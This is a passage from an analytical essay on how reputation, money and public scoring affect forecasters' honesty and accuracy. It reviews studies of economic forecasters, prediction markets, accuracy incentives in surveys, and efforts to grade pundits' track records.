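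So the comparison gives little evidence of how anonymity would affect people who forecast only anonymously. The two surveys also had different participants, which could affect the spread of forecasts. Researchers could learn more by asking the same forecasters new questions and telling a randomly chosen half that their names would appear.

### Two newer studies disagree

Of the 20 studies of economic and business forecasters that Clements (2018) lists in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, all but one found herding or exaggeration, or both. Clements argues that much of the earlier evidence comes from unreliable tests. Ordinary random variation in people's forecasts can look like either herding or exaggeration.

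Suppose a forecaster honestly expects 2% growth, as everyone else does, but a small error in her model leads her to publish 2.5%. Next quarter she corrects it to 2%. One common test would classify her as herding because she moved back towards the consensus. Another would classify her as exaggerating because her first forecast was above the consensus and turned out too high.

Clements found this contradictory pattern in the Philadelphia survey's forecasts from 1981 to 2013. One test indicated that about 60% of inflation forecasters herded, while another indicated that about half of them exaggerated. A third test, which random errors don't distort, flagged relatively few forecasters. Clements concluded that the evidence for either behaviour was "far from compelling".

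Gemmi and Valchev used the same survey and concluded that forecasters do exaggerate. They reasoned that a forecaster who wants to stand out would give too much weight to her private information and too little to public information. They used the previous quarter's average forecast as an example of public information, because the survey publishes it before the next round.

Forecasters gave the previous average forecast, which was public, too little weight for all 15 economic variables studied. Suppose the previous average forecast of growth was one percentage point above a forecaster's own. For any given revision she then made, her new forecast was on average 0.57 points too low, so she should have moved further towards the others.

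They then ran the same test on the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which bring no publicity because they stay secret for about five years. They found little sign of the bias except in forecasts of government spending, although their table also shows a significant result for consumer prices. *Biased surveys* (2026), the version in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, reaches the same overall conclusion.

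Random slips could probably produce this result too. If a slip puts a forecaster above the consensus and she doesn't revise her forecast, she will still be above it next quarter and will on average be too high. In the test, that looks like ignoring public information. Gemmi and Valchev got similar results after removing extreme forecasts, but this mainly addresses large slips, not small, routine ones.

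The comparison with the Federal Reserve has a similar weakness. Its staff agree on a single forecast, which may remove slips and overconfidence as well as the desire for attention. Gemmi and Valchev's explanation is plausible and fits what other researchers found about people who own forecasting firms, but the test can't establish that forecasters publish numbers they don't believe.

An experiment described on the Social Science Prediction Platform offers a more direct test. It involves German financial experts who forecast economic growth for a survey by the research institute ZEW Mannheim. The researchers tell a randomly chosen group of these experts what share of forecasters had previously given a lower forecast than theirs. If this group then moves its forecasts towards or away from the others', and the rest of the experts don't, the information must have caused the change. The researchers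 would still have to work out whether the experts had learned something about the economy or only how their forecasts compared with others'.

### Exaggeration can improve the average

If Gemmi and Valchev are right, exaggeration can make the average forecast more accurate. In the example with a public estimate of 2%, if growth turns out to be 4%, the forecasters' private signals will average about 4%. Their honest forecasts will average 3%, because each gives half the weight to the public estimate. If they exaggerate as contestants do, their forecasts will average 3.24%.

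Gemmi and Valchev estimate that when forecasters exaggerate their private signals, the average forecast in the Philadelphia survey becomes 30% to 100% more precise. Averaging many forecasts cancels out the errors in private signals, but not an error in the public estimate, which affects everybody. Exaggeration also makes economists seem to disagree more than they do. Gemmi and Valchev put the true spread of beliefs at 20% to 80% less than the published spread.

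A ledger that publishes only a crowd average might therefore gain from a contest that makes its individual forecasters less honest. But readers who follow one forecaster, or who use the range of forecasts to judge uncertainty, would be worse off.

### Misreporting in the laboratory

Researchers who study published surveys can't see forecasters' private signals, but experimenters can assign signals and compare them with the reports. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the reputational model in the laboratory and found widespread misreporting, even when honest reporting could have been an equilibrium, meaning that nobody would have gained by misreporting as long as everyone expected honesty.

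So a ledger that could reward honesty may not be enough to make forecasters honest. But professional forecasters have more at stake than participants in an experiment, and far more time to learn what their audience rewards, so the result may not apply to a bank's chief economist.

### When employers reward optimism

Stock analysts face pressure to be optimistic, which has little to do with standing out or fitting in. A 2003 study by Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik, cited by Marinovic and colleagues, found that analysts with a history of optimism had more successful careers, even after allowing for their accuracy.

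An analyst's employer can profit from optimism, because a bank may win business from a company that its analyst praises, and a brokerage earns commission when clients buy shares. Companies may also give optimistic analysts better access to information, which could make them more accurate on other matters.

Optimism does more harm to an average forecast than herding or exaggeration does, because it pushes everyone's forecasts in the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel it out. But optimism is easy to detect in a ledger, since an analyst whose forecasts are too high year after year will have an average error well above zero.

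Publishing that error would help investors correct for it. Whether it would change the analyst's behaviour depends on whether her employer minds, and the employer may want the optimism. Marinovic and colleagues review some more encouraging studies. One suggests that analysts with a personal reputation to protect resist conflicts of interest better. Another used brokerage mergers to study competition and found less bias where more analysts competed.

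### Contests that reward honesty

Rankings can distort probability forecasts too, even when the score behind them is proper. Forecasters get their best average result under a proper score by saying what they believe, but to win a ranking they only need to beat their rivals. Suppose two people both think an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both say 70%, they tie, and each has an even chance of the prize. If one of them says 71% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance rises to 70%.

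Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed a solution in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018), which is to let the scores set each person's odds in a lottery. With two forecasters and Brier scores from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), the rule is:

her chance of winning = ½ + ½ × (rival's score − her score)

If both forecasters say 70%, each expects a score of 0.21 and has a 50% chance of winning. If she says 90% instead, her expected score worsens to 0.25 and her chance falls to 48%. Her chance of winning now rises in proportion to any improvement in her score, so she does best by saying what she believes. For a longer contest, the organisers hold one lottery per question, award a point to each winner, and give the prize to whoever has the most points. Honesty is still her best strategy as long as she thinks the questions are unrelated.

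The lottery encourages honesty, but it also makes winning depend more on luck. If two forecasters' true Brier scores differ by 0.02, and scores vary between questions as much as in the earlier example that required 384 questions, the better forecaster would have the better average score after 384 questions about 97% of the time. Under the lottery, she would win only about 65% of the time.

An organiser with enough money could avoid the lottery by paying each forecaster according to her score alone. A public ledger that pays nobody can at least publish scores without ranks, or group forecasters whose scores are too close to separate. Newspapers could still work out who came first, but they would have less reason to report it.

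## Prediction markets and the effect of money at stake

In a prediction market, forecasters effectively pay one another for being right. They trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A contract with a 30% chance of paying $1 is worth 30 cents on average, so people usually read a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability.

### How a price records belief

The online essay *Prediction Markets*, an amateur trader's account of betting on American elections, describes a hypothetical president whose re-election contract costs 50 cents and a trader who puts the true chance at 60%. If she buys 100 contracts for $50 and her estimate is right, they will pay $60 on average, a profit of $10. If the true chance is 45%, she can expect to lose $5. If she agrees with the price, she has no reason to trade. She could get a decent score in a tournament by copying the crowd, but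 in a market she can expect to profit only if she disagrees with the price and is right.

Her purchase shows that she thinks the chance is above 50%, and the size of her bet is a clue to how far above. But nobody can work out her belief from her stake without knowing how rich and how cautious she is. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run, she would stake 20% of her funds on this contract, which is $200 if she has $1,000 and $20,000 if she has $100,000. She may also be buying insurance, for example because her job depends on the president losing.

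The price has a similar problem because it gives more weight to people with more money. Suppose 40 people think an event has an 80% chance and 60 people think it has a 30% chance, so the average belief is 50%. If each person spends $100 on the side they expect to profit from, supply and demand balance at a price of 40 cents. If each of the 40 optimists spends $300 instead, the price rises to 67 cents, even though nobody's beliefs have changed.

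When few people are trading, someone who wants to buy or sell may find no one to trade with. Some markets solve this with an automated dealer that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, describe one from the Good Judgment Project's tournament. A winning contract paid $100, and buying 100 contracts raised the price from $50 to $59.87. The project randomly assigned more than 1,300 forecasters to a market with this dealer or to one without it. The market with the dealer was more accurate, especially on questions with few traders.

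A market can publish its whole trading history without naming any traders. The project's markets showed past prices and the best standing offers. On exchanges that record trades on a public blockchain, anyone can see what an account bought and when, but usually not who owns it. Such a record is harder to edit than a blogger's archive, but traders who stay anonymous don't risk their reputations the way a columnist does.

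Prediction markets combine money, a visible record and a way of aggregating many opinions. A ledger could use any of these without the others, so it matters which of them makes market prices accurate.

### Real money and play money

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?*, tested whether real money makes prices more accurate. They compared prices for 208 American football games in autumn 2003 on two exchanges: TradeSports, a real-money exchange based in Ireland, and NewsFutures, which gave its users play money that the richest players could spend on a few prizes at monthly auctions. For each game, they used the last price before noon on game day.

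The two markets were almost equally accurate. TradeSports gave its favourites an average chance of 65.1%, and 65.9% of them won. NewsFutures gave its favourites 65.6%, and 66.8% won. Their errors correspond to Brier scores of about 0.219 for real money and 0.218 for play money, on the scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

The published margin of error on this difference is about 0.03, as large as either market's advantage over always predicting 50%. That margin was calculated as if the two markets' results were unrelated, but both markets priced the same games, and their prices differed by only 3.4 percentage points on average. A rough calculation from the published figures that allows for this gives a margin of about 0.006. With this smaller margin, the study is stronger evidence that the two markets were about equally accurate.

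The researchers also entered both markets in a contest in which 1,947 people gave probabilities for each game. After 14 weeks, NewsFutures was 11th and TradeSports 12th. The average of all the contestants' forecasts, which involved no trading, would have come 39th, ahead of about 98% of the contestants.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects may have cancelled each other out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to do research, but it also gives influence to people who got rich in other ways. On NewsFutures, players could build a fortune only by predicting well, and the largest fortunes reached 20,000 times the starting allowance.

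The lead author ran NewsFutures, so he had an interest in showing that play money works. Football is also an easy case for play money, because fans study it for pleasure and newspapers report injuries. Real money may matter much more on a dull question that takes a week of research. The play-money traders could also win prizes and a reputation, so the study doesn't show how a market would perform without rewards.

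### Markets against scored forecasts

The Good Judgment Project compared prediction markets with prediction polls, in which people state probabilities and receive Brier scores, as they would in a ledger. It randomly assigned people to a market, where they were ranked by earnings, or to a poll, where they were ranked by score. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports results for more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two seasons.

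Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But polls in which people worked in teams beat the market once the researchers used the project's algorithm to combine the forecasts. The teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The polls' lead was largest in the early stages of long questions. Pavel Atanasov, who worked on the experiment, wrote in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that polls had cut errors by 10% to 20%.

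The winning polls had teamwork as well as scoring, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trading. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) came closer to isolating it by collecting both kinds of forecast from the same people. In the tournament's third year, 535 volunteers traded in a play-money market and had to state their probability for the event before each order. The researchers scored the prices and the stated beliefs on 113 questions. The scores below use the 0-to-2 Brier scale.

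| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight on accurate people | 0.217 |
| The same, pushed towards 0% or 100% | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Halfway between the price and the 0.210 forecast | 0.210 |

The price beat the simple average by 0.056, but dropping old forecasts from the average reduced that gap by more than half. Much of the market's advantage therefore came from being up to date, since the latest price replaces earlier ones while a simple average still counts old forecasts that people never updated. A ledger can get the same benefit by leaving old forecasts out of its average.

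With all three adjustments, stated beliefs scored about 7% better than prices (the article reports 12%, which doesn't match its own scores), but this could have been luck. Combining beliefs with prices gave a statistically significant improvement over prices alone. The traders evidently knew things that didn't show up in their trades, although in theory prices should include everything traders know.

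The experiment also tested whether people's bets matched their stated beliefs. Nobody paid the volunteers for stating accurate beliefs. Even so, only 16% of their orders could be expected to lose money, judging by the trader's own stated probabilities, and some of those came from traders accepting a slightly poor price to lock in a profit. People whose stated beliefs were accurate also tended to earn more. So these volunteers mostly said what they believed without being paid to, though they also had no employer or audience to please.

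In the fourth year, Atanasov and colleagues compared markets and team polls on 136 questions, using both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. Superforecasters' combined forecasts were about 21% better than ordinary forecasters', while markets and polls were statistically tied. The superforecasters weren't randomly assigned to a market or a poll, but the result suggests that an organiser should worry more about who forecasts than about whether they trade.

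All of the project's markets used play money, so these experiments did not test the effect of large financial stakes. Atanasov acknowledged in Scientific American that strong real-money incentives among thousands of traders might improve markets. Real-money exchanges have since attracted thousands of traders, but their raw accuracy isn't enough to show whether those incentives help. An exchange will have an excellent Brier score if many of its contracts are near-certain or if it measures its prices an hour before the result. A fair test would score a poll and an exchange on the same questions at the same times, preferably after randomly assigning people to them.

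### Paying people for correct answers

Survey researchers have tested more directly whether money makes people honest. In surveys, Americans whose party holds the presidency tend to describe the economy as healthier than their opponents do, even when the question has a factual answer. They may believe what they say, or they may say it to support their party.

*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports two experiments run during George W. Bush's presidency, with 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. The researchers asked about facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and offered a randomly chosen group $1 or $2 for each correct answer. A time limit made it hard to look answers up.

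Prior and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that made a person's own party look good, minus the percentage that were wrong in a way that made it look bad. Without payment, these were 39.6% and 28.1%, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Payment reduced the bias to 6.1 points. John Bullock and colleagues published a similar experiment the same year, and Prior and colleagues describe its findings as broadly consistent with their own.

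In the 2008 experiment, another group received no money, only a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important. Bias fell from 9.9 points to 3.4, compared with 3.8 for the people who were paid. If such a message works as well as $2, a ledger might reduce this kind of bias just by making clear that answers will be checked.

### Honest belief or different guesses?

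The appeal hardly changed the share of correct answers, which rose from 33.2% to 33.5%. People made fewer errors that flattered their party and more that didn't. Many of them probably didn't know the answer and guessed in a less partisan way when asked to be careful, so payment and appeals may not have made them admit what they already knew.

Payment more plausibly revealed knowledge people already had. Across both experiments, it raised the share of correct answers from 32.3% to 36.5%. It had no effect on people who knew little about politics and reduced bias most among those who knew a lot, who had the most knowledge to withhold. But knowledgeable people are also better at working out an answer when they try, so the improvement may have come from extra effort. Experimenters can partly separate ignorance from answers given to support a party by also paying a smaller sum for "don't know".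 If a correct answer earns $2 and "don't know" earns 80 cents, people should choose "don't know" whenever they think their best guess has less than a 40% chance of being right.

*Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research, concludes that the gap between the parties' answers often doesn't come from sincere, considered differences of belief, but that its cause is hard to determine. Incentives and similar treatments also have a smaller average effect than the 2015 results suggest. They reduced partisan bias by about 25% in a reanalysis of 44 studies described by PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science.

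Payment may make less difference to forecasts than to statements of fact. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports an experiment in which a researcher named Graham offered people $2 for correct predictions about the economy after Donald Trump took office. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without payment and 0.38 with it, a decrease that could easily be due to chance.

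Perhaps people in Graham's experiment really did expect what they said, in which case they had no hidden beliefs for payment to reveal. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) argue similarly, in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, that people who can't easily check an unfamiliar claim online may sincerely believe the version that suits their party. Money can discourage people from saying what they don't believe, but it won't correct an honest mistake unless it also gets them to look for better evidence.

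The effect may also end when the payments do. Bullock and colleagues took their results to mean that worries about partisans living in different realities are overstated. Bet On It's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* objects that real elections resemble the unpaid condition, because one vote almost never decides the result, so a biased voter loses nothing by being wrong. The same objection applies to a pundit who forecasts carefully in a paid tournament but is no more careful in her column than before.

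### Leaderboards, disputes and insiders

Some markets rank traders by profit, which is a poor substitute for a Brier score. Someone who bets $100,000 on a coin flip at a fair price has a 50% chance of making $100,000. A skilled trader who makes 500 separate $100 bets at 50 cents, on events that have a 55% chance, can expect to make $5,000. A leaderboard based on profit would often rank the gambler far above the skilled trader. Showing each trader's number of separate bets and return per dollar staked would be more informative. Even then, a trader could open several accounts and publicize only the one that won.

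Rankings by earnings were less stable than rankings by Brier score in the Good Judgment Project, but they still identified skill at the very top. Atanasov and colleagues found that traders who became superforecasters through their earnings later did about as well in scored polls as those who had qualified through polls. Only 21 of the 126 superforecasters compared had just qualified through markets, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

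Disputed outcomes cause trouble in any ledger, but in a market they also distort the forecast. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI company releases a new model by 30 June, and everyone knows that the company will open it to a few hundred testers on 29 June. If traders see a 40% chance that the exchange will count this as a release, the price will be about 40 cents. A reader may think the launch is in doubt, when traders are only unsure how the exchange will rule. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by using sport, which they chose partly because its results are objective. Traders also have a reason to lobby whoever settles a dispute, and the people who settle it have a reason to rule in their own favour if they can trade too.

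Insiders create a conflict between accurate prices and honest records. An engineer who learns that the June launch has slipped to August can sell at 70 cents and push the price towards zero. Readers get a better forecast, and the trader's essay treats this as one of the main attractions of markets, since a company would like to hear from a researcher who knows that the prototypes aren't working. But the engineer may be betraying her employer's confidence, and she profits at the expense of people who couldn't have known about the delay. Her record would also look brilliant without showing any skill at forecasting, especially if she could delay the launch herself.

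Insiders can also drive away people who do honest research by making it unprofitable. For example, a trader may correctly estimate that a 50-cent contract has a 60% chance of paying out, but a third of her potential sellers already know the outcome and will sell only if the event isn't going to happen. In 30 attempts to buy, she meets 20 ordinary sellers, and the event happens in 12 of those cases. She also meets 10 insiders, who refuse to sell in the 6 cases where the event will happen and sell in the other 4. She therefore wins 12 of her 24 purchases, which at 50 cents each means she only breaks even.

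Exchanges can reduce insider trading by checking identities and barring employees from betting on their own company's announcements. A public trading record helps investigators find new accounts that bet heavily just before an announcement, but it can't prove that an account's owner was an insider, because a lucky guess would look the same in the record.

### Public bets between named people

Two people can get some of the benefits of a market by betting against each other in public. Their names are on the record, and they have to agree on the terms, the deadline and who will judge. Immanuel Kant, in a passage quoted in the trader's essay, called betting the usual test of whether someone really believes what he asserts. He wrote that a man who speaks with total confidence may be willing to bet one ducat, but realizes he could be wrong when the stake is ten.

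The odds a forecaster accepts matter more than whether she wins the bet. If two people bet $100 at even odds, each shows only that he thinks his own side is more likely than not. Someone who claims to be 90% sure should also be willing to risk $80 to win $20, since by her own estimate she would gain $10 on average. If she refuses, readers have some reason to doubt the 90%. The outcome of a single bet shows almost nothing about who is the better forecaster.

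But she may have good reasons to refuse. She might object to gambling, doubt that the other person would pay, or suspect that anyone so keen to bet knows something she doesn't. She might also be unable to afford it. Under the Kelly criterion, someone with savings of $2,000 who sincerely thinks an event is 60% likely should stake no more than $400 at even odds. If she repeatedly bet half her savings on such odds, she would end up poorer in the long run than if she had never bet. A critic with $100,000 could hold the same belief, offer her a $1,000 bet and then mock her for declining.

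Money also fails to deter people who profit from making a claim they doubt. A commentator who privately gives an event a 30% chance, but insists in public that it will probably happen, expects to lose only $40 on an even bet of $100. She could easily earn more than that from the attention. The bet would test her sincerity only if the stake were large compared with what she gains from the claim, which an opponent rarely knows.

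Public bets are more useful as evidence of what someone believes when they accept the bet than when they refuse it. A person who accepts long odds for a sum that would hurt to lose probably believes the claim, unless the publicity is worth more to them than the stake. Organisers can include people who can't afford such sums by letting them state the odds they would accept and scoring those odds like any other forecast. This removes the unfair advantage of wealth, but it again allows people to make claims they wouldn't bet on.

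## Scoring pundits, and whether audiences care

Well-known pundits rarely enter forecasting tournaments, so researchers usually have to score their accuracy without their consent. The 284 political experts in Philip Tetlock's 2005 study agreed to take part, but only anonymously.

### Experts and the chimpanzee

Published counts of the experts' forecasts range from about 27,450 to 82,361, the figure in *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* by Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues. The larger figure probably includes each probability as a separate forecast, since experts typically gave the chances of three outcomes per question, such as a country's economy growing faster, slower or at about the same rate.

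Tetlock compared the experts with simple baselines. One gave every outcome the same chance, as a chimpanzee throwing darts would. Others assumed that present conditions or recent trends would continue. According to Reason's *Study Finds Liberal Pundits More Accurate Than Conservatives*, Tetlock concluded that the chimpanzee would have beaten most of the experts. Simple extrapolation also typically beat them.

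The experts with the strongest outlooks show how random guessing could beat expert forecasts. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance, but only 15% of them happened. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% chance, and 12% happened. If we treat each rosy scenario as a yes-or-no question, the optimists' forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.38 on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. Saying 33% every time would have scored 0.16.

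According to Donaldson and colleagues' summary of the study, more popular and more educated experts were more confident but no more accurate. How experts thought mattered most. Those who draw on many ideas and doubt their own views, whom Tetlock called foxes, forecast better than those who apply one big idea to everything, whom he called hedgehogs. Fame may make people overconfident, or television producers may prefer guests who already sound confident. The study doesn't show which, but either way viewers will see many confident people who forecast no better than their less famous colleagues.

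A reader's comment under Overcoming Bias' *The 80% Forecasting Solution* suggests that foxes may be more reluctant to let anyone score them because they are less sure of themselves. If so, a ledger of volunteers would contain too many hedgehogs. Scoring people without asking them avoids this problem, but the scorer has to work with whatever they happened to say.

### Television pundits in 2008

In May 2011, five students at Hamilton College in New York presented a study of pundits' predictions. They listed 22 widely read newspaper columnists and 36 people who had appeared at least five times on the three big Sunday political talk shows, then drew 26 names at random. For each person, they read up to about 20 columns or transcripts from September 2007 to December 2008. Two students looked for predictions separately and then agreed on a list. They found 472 predictions in all.

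A correct prediction earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and a hedge earned nothing. The students divided the total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten. The economist Paul Krugman scored highest, at 8.2, with 15 correct predictions, one wrong and one hedged. The columnist Cal Thomas scored lowest, at −8.7, with one correct and 14 wrong.

The students concluded that six people did significantly better than a coin flip and four did significantly worse, while the other 16 could have been guessing. (The college's press release, *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study*, gives nine, two and 14, which add up to 25 rather than 26.) Many of the 16 had made so few predictions that even a skilled forecaster might not have done significantly better than a coin flip.

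The verdicts also depend on how one counts hedges. Sam Donaldson of ABC was right seven times, wrong nine times and hedged nine times. The students tested his seven correct answers against all 25 predictions and so rated him significantly worse than a coin flip. Without the hedges, he was right seven times out of 16, which is close to chance. His record shows that he hedged a lot, but not that he was unusually bad at forecasting.

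A coin is also a poor baseline when the questions differ in difficulty. The columnist Maureen Dowd got credit for predicting that America would have a huge number of troops in Iraq for a long time, which few people doubted. Other predictions all depended on the same event. Senator Lindsey Graham, an ally of the Republican candidate John McCain, was right in 13 of 41 predictions, and the students noted that he repeatedly predicted a McCain win in different words. Liberals scored better than conservatives overall, but the Democrats won that year, and the students sensibly drew no conclusion about other periods.

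Graham was also campaigning. A politician who says on television that his candidate will win may privately expect a defeat, so a low score could reflect loyalty rather than bad forecasting. The students hoped that more accountability would make pundits better and audiences choosier. They didn't test either idea, since their data ended more than two years before they published any scores.

### Stock-market commentators

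CXO Advisory's *Guru Grades* (2026) covers many more forecasts, all about the American stock market. Between 2005 and 2012, this investment research site collected 6,582 public forecasts by 68 commentators, including some from archives going back to 1998. It graded 46.9% of them as correct.

Shares usually rise, so CXO Advisory tried not to reward people just for predicting a rise. A bullish six-month forecast, for example, counted as correct only if the market then rose by at least the normal amount, about 4%.

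The site now also grades predictions made since 2022. By 2 December 2026 it had counted 1,222 of them, of which 42% were right. Someone who always predicted a rise on those dates would have been right 62% of the time, and someone who always predicted a fall would have been right 23%. Someone who flipped a coin each time to choose between a rise and a fall would have been right about 42% of the time, the same as the commentators.

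Eight commentators appear in both sets of grades. The last column below gives the estimated score each would have had since 2022 based only on their mix of bullish and bearish calls, using the 62% and 23% figures.

| Commentator | Right, up to 2012 | Right, since 2022 | Share of bullish calls since 2022 | Expected from that mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louis Navellier | 60% | 46% | 90% | 58% |
| Bob Doll | 55% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
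| Gary Kaltbaum | 53% | 42% | 49% | 42% |
| Marc Faber | 45% | 29% | 14% | 28% |
| Jeremy Grantham | 44% | 19% | 0% | 23% |
| Linda Schurman | 41% | 50% | 36% | 37% |
| Steven Jon Kaplan | 32% | 14% | 2% | 24% |
| Steve Saville | 24% | 25% | 13% | 28% |

Six of the eight did worse in the later period, and their average fell from about 44% to 33%. The drop doesn't show that grading hurt them, because most were bearish while the market was rising. For Doll, Kaltbaum and Faber, the mix of bullish and bearish calls explains nearly all of the score. The score of a forecaster who is always bearish depends on the market's direction, so readers need a record that covers both good and bad markets.

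Some commentators wanted to be graded. A few nominated themselves for the project, although most of them lacked a long enough record or an archive that outsiders could check. A few others offered access to their private forecasts. But people who expect a good grade have the most reason to ask for one, so we can't infer much from these volunteers about how the rest felt.

### Trackers that faded

Other projects covered more subjects, but less of their work remains. During the 2008 primaries, The Nation's *Pundit Accountability Project* announced a collection of video clips of 23 pundits, chosen mostly because they had been wrong so often. Because of how they were chosen, the collection couldn't show whether they were wrong more often than other pundits, though it could embarrass them.

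PunditTracker, a website that covered finance, politics and sport, scored predictions more carefully. According to its own description, reprinted in the blog post *Pundit Tracker* (2013), users voted on how likely each prediction was when the pundit made it. Pundits earned more credit for correct predictions that users had thought unlikely. For sport, the site could use bookmakers' odds instead. After 25 graded predictions, a pundit received a letter grade from A to F.

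This was a reasonable way to stop pundits from scoring well on easy questions, but 25 predictions are too few. Among 100 people who guess on 25 coin-flip questions, about five should get at least 17 right and look talented. PunditTracker's founders admitted that they didn't know whether their grades would predict anything. They wrote that if punditry was all luck, both the A and the F pundits would drift back to a C.

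In October 2013, Marketplace's *Sports pundits not exactly Nate Silver when it come to World Series* (2013) reported that PunditTracker had checked 63 sports pundits and found that none had picked either of the two baseball teams that reached the World Series. If each pundit had independently had even a 10% chance of naming one of them, the odds against all 63 missing would have been more than 700 to 1. But they were probably all relying on much the same information, so the 63 failures are closer to a single shared mistake. PunditTracker seems to have stopped posting after that. How it ended is unclear, and it apparently never published an answer to its own question about whether the grades were predictive.

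Metaculus' *Public Figure Predictions* instead compares what public figures say with forecasts by Metaculus users. Users submit a quotation with a link to the source, and others attach a forecasting question with the same terms. One early example in Metaculus' *[Updated] Public Figure Predictions* was Elon Musk's claim that SpaceX's Starship would carry passengers around the Moon in 2023. The comparison shows whether a claim was surprising when someone made it, but the feature relies on volunteers to notice claims, and they are more likely to notice the outrageous ones. In November 2025 Metaculus still called the feature experimental, and it is unclear whether anyone maintains it now.

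Even a well-kept record may not allow a fair comparison between pundits. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses 25 predictions for 2021 that the columnist Matt Yglesias published voluntarily, with probabilities. Metaculus users forecast some of the same events and mostly agreed with him, except on whether Israel and Saudi Arabia would establish diplomatic relations, which he gave a 70% chance and they gave 38%. But the Metaculus users had about two more months of news and could see his numbers. Two pundits would rarely answer the same questions, since part of the job is knowing which subjects to avoid.

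### The missing comparison

None of these projects compared the same pundits before and after scoring, or compared them with similar pundits who weren't publicly scored, so none can show whether scoring changed anyone. No published study appears to do so.

CXO Advisory's figures allow a crude before-and-after comparison. The site began collecting forecasts in 2005, so the project could not have influenced earlier ones. Its running totals imply that about 47% of forecasts were right both before 2005 (2,138 forecasts) and from 2005 to 2012 (roughly 4,400). If grading improved the commentators' accuracy, the improvement was too small to see here. But CXO Advisory points out that the mix of active commentators kept changing. The market changed too, the graders may have become stricter, and many of the commentators may not have known or cared that an investment site was grading them.

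A proper experiment would be feasible. Researchers could score 200 columnists in private, then publish the records of a randomly chosen 100 and send those records to the columnists' editors. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 47% to 50%, they would need about 4,400 unrelated predictions from each group, or 44 per columnist. A change in how often columnists hedge, or in whether they make checkable claims at all, might be detectable much sooner.

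### Why a bad score may cost nothing

A pundit has little reason to fear a bad score unless readers or employers act on it. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) tested whether people judge advisers by their accuracy. When people could see how accurate advisers had been, confidence helped the accurate ones, but people rated confident advisers who had been wrong low on credibility. When information about accuracy was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were more persuasive whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying the records of advisers who sounded more confident.

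That is partly encouraging for public ledgers, because people did use accuracy when it was in front of them. But a score on a separate website is more like the version that costs something, because readers have to know it exists, look it up and understand it. They may also see the least reason to look up the pundits who most need checking.

Ben Smith and Jadrian Wooten's study of sports pundits' tweets, also from 2013, suggests that confidence attracts an audience outside the laboratory too. In predictions about baseball playoffs and the Super Bowl, confident language was associated with a larger gain in followers than accuracy was. The language itself may not have attracted the followers, since confident people may simply write livelier tweets. Followers may also have been reasonable to ignore accuracy, because a few weeks of playoff games provide very little evidence of who can forecast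 baseball.

Whether audiences want accuracy probably depends on the subject. An opinion piece from Religion News Service argues that everyone wants an accurate weather forecast, while sports fans and political partisans often prefer to hear that their side will win. A voter who enjoys a bad forecast loses almost nothing, unlike an investor who loses money by following one.

### Hanson's argument about demand

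The economist Robin Hanson guesses on Overcoming Bias that simply recording forecasts and checking them later would bring 80% of the benefit of prediction markets. Keeping these records would take some trouble, but companies pay auditors to check their accounts because investors insist on it. Hanson argues that if customers cared enough about track records, pundits and doctors would have them too.

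*Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?*, published in Cato Unbound, suggests that people mostly want other things from forecasters. Readers enjoy clever commentary and like to associate themselves with impressive people who share their outlook. Hedgehogs suit this purpose because their views are easy to recognise. For managers, an accurate forecast of failure could scare off the supporters they need to keep a project together. Managers may also avoid keeping a record of who warned them, because others could use it to blame them later.

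Hanson's evidence is anecdotal. When he tried to sell internal prediction markets to firms, they usually accepted that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but still didn't want them. Business professors told him that firms were seldom interested in experiments to test their methods. A reporter told him that a large media company in the Washington area had abandoned a big project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers weren't interested. These stories are consistent, but some are second-hand, and the firms that turned him down may have had reasons they didn't tell him.

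Two other essays in that debate also bear on Hanson's argument, though they were written in reply to the opening piece by Dan Gardner and Tetlock. The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs, arguing that a few simple principles can be more useful in policy debates than trying to account for everything. If he is right, readers may have good reasons to follow a pundit with a poor forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that a columnist who predicts no better than the markets can still explain well why wealth statistics mislead. In the other essay, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita criticised the preference for experts as a bias in favour of "wisdom" and against the scientific method.

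A simpler explanation than Hanson's is that checking a pundit's record takes hours and each reader gains only a little from it, so nobody does it even if they would all like to know the result. If effort is the main obstacle, readers will start using scores once they are free and easy to see, whereas if Hanson is right, most will still ignore them. The experiment by Sah and colleagues somewhat supports the effort explanation, but its participants had no favourite columnist they wanted to keep admiring.

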